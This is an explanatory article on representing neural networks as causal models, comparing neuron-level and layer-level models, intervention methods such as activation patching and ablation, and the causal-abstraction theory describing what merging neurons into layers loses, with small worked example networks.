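# Neuron-level and layer-level causal models of neural networks, and what is lost between them

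## Neural networks as causal models

A neural network is a long calculation made of small steps. It starts from a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for the words of a sentence. Each neuron multiplies some earlier numbers by fixed weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are usually arranged in layers. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives the output. Training sets the weights. After training, anyone with the weights could in principle redo the calculation by hand, but it is so large that redoing it would explain very little.

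Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, borrow tools from the study of cause and effect. They represent a network as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from other variables. Researchers can intervene on these variables. The same network can have a neuron-level model, in which each activation is a variable, and a layer-level model, in which all the activations in a layer form one variable whose value is a vector (a list of numbers). The layer-level model is far smaller and easier to examine, but it leaves out some of the neuron-level model's causal relations.

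### The computation graph is the causal graph

The formal definition goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the version that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use for language models, a causal model has outside variables $U$, whose values nothing in the model determines, and inner variables $V$. Each inner variable has a function that fixes its value from the values of its parents:

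$$v_i = f_i(pa_i)$$

A probability distribution $P(u)$ over the outside variables completes the definition. The causal graph has an arrow from every parent to its child. The values of the outside variables determine the values of all the other variables.

A feedforward network, meaning one without loops, fits this definition with nothing left over. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, spells out the match for a plain layered network. The inputs are the outside variables, the activations are the inner ones, and neuron $i$ in layer $l$ has the function

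$$a_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,a_j^{(l-1)} + b_i\Big)$$

where the $W_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_i$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the simple function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The computation graph, which records which step feeds which, is then the causal graph. The distribution $P(u)$ is up to the researcher: *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives arithmetic prompts and factual questions as examples, depending on the behaviour that needs explaining.

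*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) derives the causal graph from the model's functions rather than specifying it separately. One variable is a parent of another, with an arrow from the first to the second, if changing the first changes the second under at least one setting of all the remaining variables. A connection with weight zero therefore gives no arrow. Because one setting is enough, an arrow can be present even if changing the parent makes no difference on nearly every input, for instance because a downstream ReLU almost always outputs zero.

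These causal models describe the network's own computation. McGrath and colleagues explicitly do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally. A network's causal structure can differ from that of the world, as in an example from *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023), where a network predicts a person's income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education in the world, and education affects the job, but in the network these are three input neurons with no connections between them, so changing the status input leaves the education input unchanged. Reddy and colleagues have to add connections among the inputs, following a causal graph that they supply themselves, before the network can represent the effect of status through education.

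### Everything is known except what it means

Causal inference usually has to be done with missing information. For example, nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without a drug on the same occasion. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this problem does not arise for a neural network, because a researcher can run the same sentence twice, once unchanged and once with any alteration. McGrath and colleagues describe the situation as almost the reverse of the usual one, since the causal model is known with certainty down to the individual parameter, and a researcher can read every variable at once and carry out long chains of interventions quickly.

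This makes some of the usual questions trivial. Testing whether one neuron has any influence on a later one mostly reproduces the wiring diagram, as Bleher observes, and the researcher already has that diagram. The open questions are how large the influence is, which inputs it occurs on, and which route it takes.

Neuron-level causal models have many variables, and these lack obvious meanings. Vig and colleagues tested individual neurons in versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models, whose smallest standard member has 117 million parameters. Such a search needs a separate run for each neuron on each input, and *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) calls it impractical for models with billions of parameters. Testing combinations of neurons takes far more runs, since $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. Even if every effect were measured,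 the results would be hard to interpret. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that has no sensible label because it responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

The natural response is to group neurons and treat each group as one variable, much as a meteorologist works with air pressure rather than individual molecules. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers because they knew of no established way to form smaller groups, though they expected layers to be too coarse to capture some of what happens in the network.

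### Ways of intervening

A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of the values of its causes. Pearl writes this as $do(Z = z')$. In the model, the constant $z'$ replaces the function for $Z$, which removes the arrows into $Z$ but keeps the arrows out of it. The expression $Y(u \mid do(Z=z'))$ is the value $Y$ then takes on input $u$.

A soft intervention replaces the function with another function, or with a distribution over values, and $Z$ may still depend on its causes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives setting a neuron to zero as an example of a hard intervention, and replacing the computation of a group of neurons with an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant) as an example of a soft one.

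Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a component's activation on input $x$ with its activation on another input $x'$, so the intervention is $do(Z = Z(x'))$. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, $x$ is "The key", $x'$ is "The keys", and the outcome is how much higher the model scores "is" than "are" as the next word. Patching a neuron's activation from the plural run into the singular run shows whether that neuron carries grammatical number. Because the inputs differ only in number, the test is precise, but it misses neurons that the task needs equally in both.

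Ablation tries to remove a component. But as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) puts it for transformers, the architecture of most current language models, there is no null value for a component's output, and something has to go in its place. McGrath and colleagues write the common choices as follows:

- zero ablation: $\tilde z = 0$
- mean ablation: $\tilde z = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P(u)}[Z(u)]$
- resample ablation: $\tilde z = Z(\tilde u)$, with $\tilde u$ drawn at random from $P(u)$

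With resampling, each run is a hard intervention, and the average over many runs amounts to a soft intervention in which $Z$ follows a distribution. Mean ablation and resampling can give different results. Suppose a neuron takes the values $-1$ and $1$ equally often and the output is its absolute value. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 0 and gives an output of 0, which the intact network never produces. Resampling sets the neuron to $-1$ or $1$, so the output is always 1.

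Replacing a component's output with zero is the simplest choice and probably the hardest to defend. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) point out that a replacement value deletes information about the input, as intended, but may also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. To estimate how much each effect contributes, they searched for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. That constant also carries no information about the input, so any further damage from zero, the mean or a resampled value must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, the best constant did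 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean, so most of the damage from zero ablation on this task was spoofing.

The choice of replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* removes the components that its method identifies as necessary for a prediction, and the results with the three replacements agree to within seven percentage points. When it keeps only those components and replaces everything else, the prediction survives in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The higher rate with zeros is misleading, because zeros also remove the components that were pushing against the prediction.

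Bleher objects to setting activations to zero because the result is usually a state that no input could produce, and proposes shifting the input gradually until the chosen neurons become inactive, so that every state along the way is one the network can reach. However, this also changes activations in the rest of the network, including those of neurons upstream. In a small hand-built classifier, Bleher's method finds links in both directions between first-layer neurons and a later neuron that they feed. These links are not the arrows of the causal model, which only run forwards.

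### Total, direct and indirect effects

An intervention on a component can reach the output by several routes, and the standard definitions separate them. Let $z$ be the value of $Z$ on input $u$, and let $M$ stand for all inner variables other than $Z$ and the output $Y$. The total effect of changing $z$ to $z'$ lets everything downstream respond:

$$TE = Y(u \mid do(Z=z')) - Y(u \mid do(Z=z))$$

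The direct effect holds all other variables at their original values $m(u)$:

$$DE = Y(u \mid do(Z=z', M=m(u))) - Y(u \mid do(Z=z))$$

The indirect effect does the opposite. It leaves $Z$ as it was and gives the other variables the values $m_{z'}(u)$ that they would take if $Z$ were $z'$:

$$IE = Y(u \mid do(Z=z, M=m_{z'}(u))) - Y(u \mid do(Z=z))$$

(McGrath and colleagues take the values of $M$ in this last formula from the run on another input. The results can differ when that input changes $M$ by routes that bypass $Z$.)

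*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that the direct and indirect effects, as Vig and colleagues define them, are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models. They can fall short of it when a model multiplies variables. For example, if $M$ copies $Z$ and $Y = Z \cdot M$, changing $Z$ from 1 to 2 raises $Y$ from 1 to 4. The total effect is 3, but the direct and indirect effects are 1 each. The remaining 1 appears only when both factors change together. Transformers contain many such products, because their attention layers multiply activations by weights computed from other activations. Still, Vig and colleagues found that the sum came close to the total in their experiments on gender bias, a result they call surprising.

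Whether an effect is called total or indirect also depends on where the change is taken to start. Vig and colleagues start from the input. They give GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and divide the probability of "he" by that of "she", which gives about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. They call the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or roughly 92.6, the total effect of changing the word. If they keep "nurse" and patch in one neuron's value from the "man" sentence, they call the result the word's indirect effect through that neuron. McGrath and colleagues start from the component, so they call the effect of the same operation a total effect. Mueller and colleagues also call it an indirect effect but subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign. Starting from the component is more convenient for comparing neurons with layers.

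### A network with two paths

A very small network shows the definitions at work. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, neither of them negative, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output:

$$h_1 = x_1, \quad h_2 = x_2, \qquad g_1 = h_1, \quad g_2 = h_2, \qquad y = g_1 - g_2$$

ReLU neurons with weights of 1 and 0 compute exactly this, because ReLU does not change non-negative numbers. The causal graph has two paths that meet only at the output: $x_1 \to h_1 \to g_1 \to y$ and $x_2 \to h_2 \to g_2 \to y$.

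On the input $(3, 2)$ the output is 1. Setting $h_1$ to 0 lowers $g_1$ to 0, leaves $g_2$ at 2, and changes the output to $-2$, so the total effect is $-3$. If we set $h_1$ to 0 but hold $g_1$ at its original value of 3, the output stays at 1, so the direct effect is 0. If we instead leave $h_1$ at 3 and set $g_1$ to 0, the output is again $-2$. The effect of $h_1$ is therefore entirely indirect, through $g_1$.

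We can also patch in a value from another run. The network outputs 1 on the input $(5, 4)$, as it does on $(3, 2)$. Copying only $h_1$ from the run on $(5, 4)$ into the run on $(3, 2)$ changes the output to $5 - 2 = 3$, which neither input produces without the patch.

Each of these findings depends on treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ as separate variables. A layer-level model combines them into one variable $H = (h_1, h_2)$, with one arrow to $G = (g_1, g_2)$. That arrow does not show that $h_1$ acts on the output through $g_1$ and not through $g_2$.

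## Building a layer-level model from a neuron-level one

In the network with two paths, the layer-level model replaced $h_1$ and $h_2$ with one variable $H$. Before anyone relies on such a model, it must be correct both on ordinary inputs and when somebody intervenes.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives an example from medicine of how a plausible coarse variable can fail. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments that raised or lowered it through diet gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount, yet one helps the patient and the other harms them. A model that includes only the total cannot correctly predict the effect of raising it.

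### Two maps and one requirement

Call the fine model $\mathcal{M}$ and the coarse model $\mathcal{M}^*$. Two maps connect them. The map $\tau$ takes a complete state of the fine model, with a value for every variable, and returns a complete state of the coarse model. The map $\omega$ takes an intervention on the fine model and returns an intervention on the coarse one. If $\text{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_i)$ is the state that $\mathcal{M}$ reaches under intervention $i$, the requirement is

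$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_i)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{M}^*_{\omega(i)})$$

for every $i$ on which $\omega$ is defined. Intervening and then translating has to give the same result as translating and then intervening.

Suppose the two-path network receives the input $(3, 2)$ and $i$ sets $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 4. In the fine model, $g_1$ becomes 0, $g_2$ becomes 4 and the output is $-4$, which translates to $H = (0, 4)$, $G = (0, 4)$ and $y = -4$. If we translate the intervention first, $\omega(i)$ sets $H$ to $(0, 4)$. The coarse model copies this into $G$, subtracts the second number from the first, and also outputs $-4$.

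Suppose we had summarised the layer by the sum $h_1 + h_2$ instead. Setting the two neurons to $(3, 2)$ or $(2, 3)$ gives a sum of 5 either way, but the outputs are 1 and $-1$ respectively, so the output is not a function of the sum. This is the same problem as in the cholesterol example.

### How the requirement became stricter

Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model that meets the requirement an exact transformation of the fine one. Their models have random outside variables, so the comparison is between probability distributions over states rather than single states. Each model also has a list of allowed interventions, and adding to the list can make an exact transformation inexact.

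They require $\omega$ to map at least one fine intervention to every allowed coarse intervention. They also require $\omega$ to preserve order, so if one fine intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its coarse counterpart must extend the other's. One of their examples shows why order matters. Let $X_1$ always equal 1, let $X_2$ vary at random, and let the coarse variable be their sum. Fixing $X_2$ at 0 makes the sum 1, and then fixing $X_1$ at 0 as well makes the sum 0. In the fine model, the second step adds to the first, but in the coarse model, setting the sum to 0 requires undoing the intervention that set it to 1. The two models therefore differ in which interventions can be combined, even though all their probability distributions match.

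Exact transformations can be chained. If a layer-level model is an exact transformation of the neuron-level model, and a model made of larger blocks is an exact transformation of the layer-level model, the block model is also an exact transformation of the neuron-level model. A researcher can therefore coarsen a network in stages and check each stage separately.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that the definition is far too permissive. Under it, two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other if neither allows interventions, each has a single possible input, and every state of each model is mapped to the single state that the other reaches. They instead require a match for every probability distribution over the inputs, which makes accidental agreement less likely.

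That still allows a case relevant to layers. In one model, $X_2$ copies $X_1$, so there is an arrow between them. In the other, the two variables are unconnected. If we allow only interventions on $X_1$ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second, then both models end with two equal values under every allowed intervention. Each counts as a transformation of the other, although only one has the arrow. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar case, in which the coarse model loses a causal relation but the transformation is still exact.

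Beckers and Halpern attribute the problem to the freedom to choose $\omega$. In their example, $\tau$ leaves every state unchanged, while $\omega$ turns "set $X_1$ to 0" into "set both variables to 0". They remove this freedom by computing $\omega$ from $\tau$. Their rule applies $\tau$ to every fine state compatible with a fine intervention. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention, $\omega$ maps the fine intervention to that coarse one. Otherwise, $\omega$ is undefined for that fine intervention.

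In the two-path network, the states with $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 4$ translate to all the states with $H = (0, 4)$, so the counterpart of setting both neurons to these values is $do(H = (0, 4))$. Setting $h_1$ alone has no counterpart, because the coarse model has no intervention that fixes half of $H$. The requirement does not apply in that case, so the coarse model can satisfy the requirement without representing the experiment.

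Beckers and Halpern also require $\tau$ to reach every coarse state. Otherwise, a coarse model could include a switch that is always on, with arbitrary equations for what would happen if it were off, and still count as an abstraction. If every possible coarse intervention also has a counterpart in the fine model, they call the coarse model a strong abstraction.

### Constructive abstraction

The most useful version for neural networks is a narrower one called constructive abstraction. The researcher sorts the fine variables into non-overlapping groups. Each coarse variable $X$ has its own group $\Pi_X$ and a map $\pi_X$ that computes the value of $X$ from the values in that group. One further group, which may be empty, holds the variables that the coarse model leaves out. As *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out, the maps $\pi_X$ determine $\tau$, and $\tau$ determines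 $\omega$. So once the researcher has chosen the groups and the maps, they only have to check whether the requirement holds.

Beckers and Halpern give an example of what can go wrong if groups overlap. The fine model has an object's speed $v$, height $h$ and mass $m$, and the coarse model has its kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ and its potential energy $9.81\,mh$. Both energies depend on mass. If we fix only the mass, every pair of energies is still possible, because speed and height can vary. Under the rule for $\omega$, setting the mass therefore corresponds to no intervention on the coarse model, yet it changes both energies. The coarse model is still usable if we allow only interventions that set all three quantities at once, but it is not a strong abstraction.

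Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture can hold only if those conditions rule out these examples.

Geiger and colleagues adapted the theory to trained networks. They leave out probability, because a network's calculation is deterministic, and they let $\pi_X$ be undefined for some settings of a group, where Beckers and Halpern wanted a coarse value for every setting. They also show that any choice of groups and maps amounts to three operations, carried out in this order:

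- marginalisation drops variables and links their causes directly to their effects
- a variable merge turns each remaining group into one vector-valued variable that keeps all the group's values
- a value merge treats several values of a variable as one value

Applying the operations does not guarantee a constructive abstraction. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y = X + 2$. A value merge that combines the two values of $X$ leaves a coarse model in which $X$ no longer determines whether $Y$ is 2 or 3.

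Rubenstein and colleagues prove that marginalising a variable in the middle of an acyclic model is exact if no allowed intervention touches that variable. Without this condition, a dropped neuron behaves like the mass in the energy example. The rule maps "set this neuron to 0" to "do nothing", although the output may change. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) avoids this problem by considering only interventions on groups that have a coarse counterpart. It can then treat a logic circuit as a constructive abstraction of a small ReLU network while leaving out the network's entire second hidden layer.

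### The maximum of two numbers

Geiger and colleagues work through the operations on a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons:

$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3)$$

At most one of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is above zero, and their sum is the distance between the inputs. The sum of two numbers plus the distance between them is twice the larger number, so halving it gives the maximum. On the input $(3, 5)$, the hidden neurons have values 0, 2 and 8, and the output is $10/2 = 5$.

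The first step drops $y_3$. Because both inputs are positive, the ReLU in $y_3$ never does anything, and we can write $x_1 + x_2$ in its place:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$$

On $(3, 5)$ this gives $(0 + 2 + 3 + 5)/2 = 5$, as before. The shorter formula depends on the inputs being positive. On $(-3, -5)$ the original network outputs 1, while the formula gives $-3$. To drop $y_3$ for all inputs, we would have to write $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ into the function for $z$.

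In the original causal graph, every path from an input to the output ran through a hidden neuron. The new graph also has arrows directly from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $z$, although the network has no such connections.

```
before:           x1, x2 → y1, y2, y3 → z
after dropping:   x1, x2 → y1, y2 → z
                  x1, x2 → z
```

The new arrows change direct effects. Suppose we raise $x_1$ from 3 to 4 and hold all the other variables except the output at their original values. In the original model, $y_3$ is one of the variables we hold, so the output stays at 5 and the direct effect is 0. The smaller model has no $y_3$, so the output rises to $(0 + 2 + 4 + 5)/2 = 5.5$ and the direct effect is 0.5. Both answers are correct, because an effect is direct only relative to the variables in a model. The total effect is 0 in both models, because the maximum of 4 and 5 is still 5.

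The second step merges $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable:

$$Y^* = (y_1, y_2) = \big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\ \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)\big)$$

Its value is a pair of numbers. On $(3, 5)$ that pair is $(0, 2)$, and the function for $z$ adds both entries of the pair to the inputs and halves the sum, which again gives 5.

The merged model also gets interventions right. Setting $y_1$ to 4 and $y_2$ to 1 in the original network, on the same input, gives $(4 + 1 + 8)/2 = 6.5$. Setting $Y^*$ to $(4, 1)$ in the merged model gives $(4 + 1 + 3 + 5)/2 = 6.5$. No input could produce the pair $(4, 1)$, because one of the two neurons is always at zero, but the models agree on it anyway. If we set $y_3$ to 0 in the original network, however, the output falls to 1, and the merged model has nothing to set. (Geiger and colleagues go on to replace the pair by a single yes-or-no value, and that is a value merge.)

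### A merged layer keeps every number

The layer-level model of this network is simpler than the model that Geiger and colleagues build. We drop nothing and use only the variable merge, which combines all three hidden neurons into one variable $Y = (y_1, y_2, y_3)$. On the input $(3, 5)$, $Y$ has the value $(0, 2, 8)$. No arrow runs directly from the inputs to the output.

That makes the layer-level model exact for any layered network, whatever its weights. The map $\tau$ does no more than put brackets around the activations of each layer, and we can always take the brackets off again. The function for a layer is the list of the functions for its neurons:

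$$A^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W A^{(l-1)} + b\big)$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is the vector of all activations in layer $l$, $b$ is now a vector, and $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. If we set every neuron in a layer to a chosen value, the neuron-level and layer-level models carry out the same multiplications and additions from that point on, so they must agree.

A layer differs from most coarse variables in science because the value of $Y$ includes the exact value of $y_2$. A temperature, for example, is only an average over molecules. In Beckers and Halpern's election example, 99 voters become three groups, and the coarse model records only how many people in each group voted in favour, which is not enough to determine how voter 3 voted.

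A pure merge of neurons into layers therefore keeps every activation value and does not average neurons together. If the merged model loses anything, the loss must be in its arrows or in the interventions it allows. Activation values are lost only if a researcher then replaces the layer's vector with something shorter, such as its mean or a label.

### Which neurons may share a variable

A grouping can be bad even if it keeps all the numbers, because it can introduce a cycle. Suppose $A_1$ affects $B$, and $B$ affects $A_2$. If we merge $A_1$ and $A_2$ into a variable $A$, then the first entry of $A$ affects $B$, and $B$ affects the second entry of $A$. The coarse graph therefore has a cycle between $A$ and $B$, although the fine graph has no cycles.

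The cycle follows from the usual rule for drawing a graph of groups, set out in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026). One group has an arrow to another exactly when some member of the first has an arrow to some member of the second. A cycle can arise even if no path leaves a group and comes back to it. In the two-path network, if $h_1$ and $g_2$ are in one group and $g_1$ and $h_2$ are in another, the connection from $h_1$ to $g_1$ gives an arrow from the first group to the second, and the connection from $h_2$ to $g_2$ gives an arrow back.

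The grouped model avoids cycles only if the groups can be numbered so that no connection runs from a higher number to a lower one. Layers meet this condition because each depends only on earlier ones, even when a connection skips a layer. Groups of neurons within a layer and blocks of neighbouring layers also meet it. A grouping fails if one group contains neurons from both an early layer and a late one while another group contains the steps in between.

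A causal model with cycles can still be meaningful. Geiger and colleagues remark that abstraction often creates cycles, and Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model with cycles can be an exact transformation of one without. Their example is a process that runs until it settles. The fine model has a variable for each quantity at each moment, and its arrows only point forward in time. The coarse model describes the values the quantities settle at, and two of these values can each depend on the other.

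A single pass through a feedforward network doesn't settle in this way, so a cycle in its coarse graph would come only from how we grouped the neurons. In the example with crossed groups, we can still compute every value correctly, but we have to compute the entries one at a time instead of one whole variable after another. The graph also makes two separate paths in the network look like mutual influence.

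### Compositional and multi-level abstraction

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory in ways that matter for networks. One of them, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026), restates it in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. Lorenz and Tull complain that the field has several closely related definitions and no agreement on which suits which situation. Their account starts from queries, the questions someone puts to a model. One query is how the output depends on the input and on the value we set $Z$ to, with that value left unspecified.

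An upward abstraction maps concrete interventions on the fine model to their coarse counterparts, as $\omega$ does. A downward abstraction maps each coarse query to the fine query that answers it. For example, it maps "intervene on the merged variable $Y^*$" to "intervene on $y_1$ and $y_2$ together". Lorenz and Tull argue that constructive abstraction is fundamentally downward, although most papers present it as upward. The downward version also avoids the problem of dropped variables, because no coarse query maps to an intervention on $y_3$, so those interventions don't have to be ruled out.

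Constructive abstraction compares how whole models respond to an intervention, so a coarse model can pass even if its individual functions do not match identifiable pieces of the fine one. Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter test, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each coarse function must match a particular arrangement of fine functions. They characterise the groupings for which this is possible, but leave open how often familiar abstractions qualify. Layer-level models qualify because each layer's function consists of the functions of its neurons side by side.

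Schooltink and Zennaro relax a different assumption, that one fine model has to cover everything in the coarse model. Their embeddings fit several fine models into parts of a single coarse one. In their ecology example, one research group has a model of hunters, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, and another has a model of wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. Both fit into a coarse model of humans, predators, deer and squirrels once we add together the two deer species, and likewise the wolves and eagles. In a simulation with 2,000 samples from the first model and 4,000 from the second, pooling the data reduced the error in the estimated joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution was 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate datasets and 0.22 for the pooled one.

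Schooltink and Zennaro do not apply this to neural networks, but researchers often face the same situation there, when they study a few layers neuron by neuron and treat the rest as wholes. Their results also show that the coarse model may not be unique, even if every fine model fits its part of it perfectly. They conjecture that it would be unique if each of its arrows, including those that stand for hidden common causes, were constrained by at least one fine model. A trained network's weights determine the entire layer-level model, so the ambiguity arises only when somebody assembles a coarse model from separate studies of the network's parts.

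## Causal relations that disappear when neurons are merged

A trained network's weights determine its layer-level model, but the layer-level graph is not enough to reconstruct the wiring between neurons. Merging also rules out experiments on part of a layer and lets opposite effects within a layer cancel. This happens even though the merged variable keeps every activation value. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, show that grouping the nodes of a causal graph corresponds to a consistent abstraction that maps values one to one.

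### One arrow for many wirings

There are $n^2$ possible connections between two layers of $n$ neurons, and each may be present or absent, so there are $2^{n^2}$ wiring patterns. When each layer is merged into one node, the pattern with no connections produces no arrow, and the other $2^{n^2} - 1$ all produce the same single arrow. That is 15 patterns for layers of two neurons, 511 for three, and more than $10^{30}$ for ten.

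In the two-path network, $h_1$ feeds only $g_1$, $h_2$ feeds only $g_2$, and the output is $x_1 - x_2$. If we swap the connections, so that $h_1$ feeds $g_2$ and $h_2$ feeds $g_1$, the output becomes $x_2 - x_1$. If we keep only the connection from $h_1$ to $g_1$, the output is $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on it. The layer-level graph is $H \to G \to y$ in all three cases.

Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs*, developed a theory of such graphs, which they call cluster DAGs (a DAG is a directed graph without cycles). They were addressing a different problem, in which the researcher does not know the fine graph. In their example, a data scientist wants to know how the drug lisinopril affects the risk of stroke. Age, blood pressure, other illnesses and medication history all come before the prescription, but the data scientist may not know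 how these four affect each other, and so puts them in one cluster. The cluster graph then stands for every finer graph with the same arrows between clusters, whatever the arrows within them, so a conclusion is safe only if it holds in all of those finer graphs.

This makes missing arrows more informative than arrows. A graph separates two variables, given some others, if those others block every path between the two. Separated variables are statistically independent once the others are known. Anand and colleagues prove that if a cluster graph separates two clusters, every compatible finer graph does too. If the cluster graph connects them, some compatible finer graph also connects them, but others may not. In $H \to G \to y$, the missing arrow from $H$ to $y$ therefore means that no neuron in $H$ affects the output except through $G$. The arrow from $H$ to $G$ means only that at least one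 neuron in $H$ feeds at least one in $G$.

In their work on multi-level embeddings, Schooltink and Zennaro use a similar one-way standard. They count a coarse graph as consistent if every constraint it implies holds in the fine graph, which may have further constraints.

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) gives a case where this matters for independence. When two independent causes have a common effect, learning the effect usually makes each cause informative about the other. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and a neuron in $H$ computes their sum. If we know that the sum is 5 and learn that $x_1$ is 3, we can infer that $x_2$ is 2. In the two-path network, no neuron in $H$ combines the inputs, so knowing $H$ creates no such link. Both networks have the same merged graph, $x_1 \to H \leftarrow x_2$.

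Chikahara deals with this by labeling each such triple of clusters, using a notation that Anand and colleagues introduced in 2025. The label records whether the outer two clusters are connected until we condition on the middle one, only after we do, or never. In the two-path network, the label would be "never". These labels restore the information about independence, but they do not show which neuron feeds which.

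Replacing each group with a sum, rather than keeping it as a vector, can lose more of the causal structure. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) proves that in linear systems the sums inherit the conditional independences of the underlying variables, and reports simulations of nonlinear systems in which they do not.

### Paths that exist only in the merged graph

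A merged graph can also show an effect that does not exist. For example, a network may have inputs $x$ and $w$, hidden neurons $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = w$, and output $y = h_2$. The input $x$ has no effect on $y$, because $y$ does not depend on $h_1$. Merging $h_1$ and $h_2$ into one node $H$ produces a graph with the path $x \to H \to y$.

Each arrow on this path is correct, because changing $x$ changes $H$, and some changes to $H$ change $y$. But $y$ depends only on the second entry of $H$. With $w$ at 2, raising $x$ from 3 to 5 changes $H$ from $(3, 2)$ to $(5, 2)$, so $y$ stays the same. Calculating with the merged model's functions gives the right answer, but someone who reasons only from the graph will wrongly conclude that $x$ affects $y$.

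Neuron-level graphs can also mislead in this way when causal effects cancel. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the standard example, in which $X$ affects $Z$ both directly and through $Y$, and the two contributions cancel. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data usually assume faithfulness, which means that such cancellations do not occur. Cancellation requires parameters that match exactly, whereas grouping creates the false path from $x$ to $y$ without any such coincidence. Grouping variables can therefore make a faithful fine graph unfaithful. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023) derives a sufficient condition for preventing this.

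Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*, give a condition that is easier to apply to layers. A group of variables is coherent if, for every outside variable that feeds the group and every outside variable that the group feeds, a directed path runs from the first to the second through members of the group alone. They prove that merging a coherent group creates no cycles and no new directed connections between variables outside it.

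In the two-path network, the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$ is not coherent. The input $x_1$ feeds the group and the group feeds $g_2$, but no path runs from $x_1$ through the layer to $g_2$. Merging the layer creates such a path. A fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives from everything in the previous layer and feeds everything in the next, is always coherent. It also meets an older and stricter condition from *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (Tikka, Helske and Karvanen, 2021), which requires, among other things, that all members with causes outside the group have the same outside causes, and that all members with effects outside the group have the same outside effects.

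Layers are not always the best groups. Tabell, Nykänen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs*, define a class of coherent groups called conduits, and give an algorithm that finds all of them in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. (Checking every possible group would take exponentially long.) In the two-path network, $\{h_1, h_2\}$ is not a conduit, but $\{h_1, g_1\}$ and $\{h_2, g_2\}$ are. If we merge these pairs into variables $A$ and $B$, the graph becomes

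```
x1 → A → y
x2 → B → y
```

This graph has as few hidden variables as the layer-level graph, and it still shows the two separate paths. When the wiring is sparse, grouping neurons along the paths can preserve more causal relations than grouping them across the paths.

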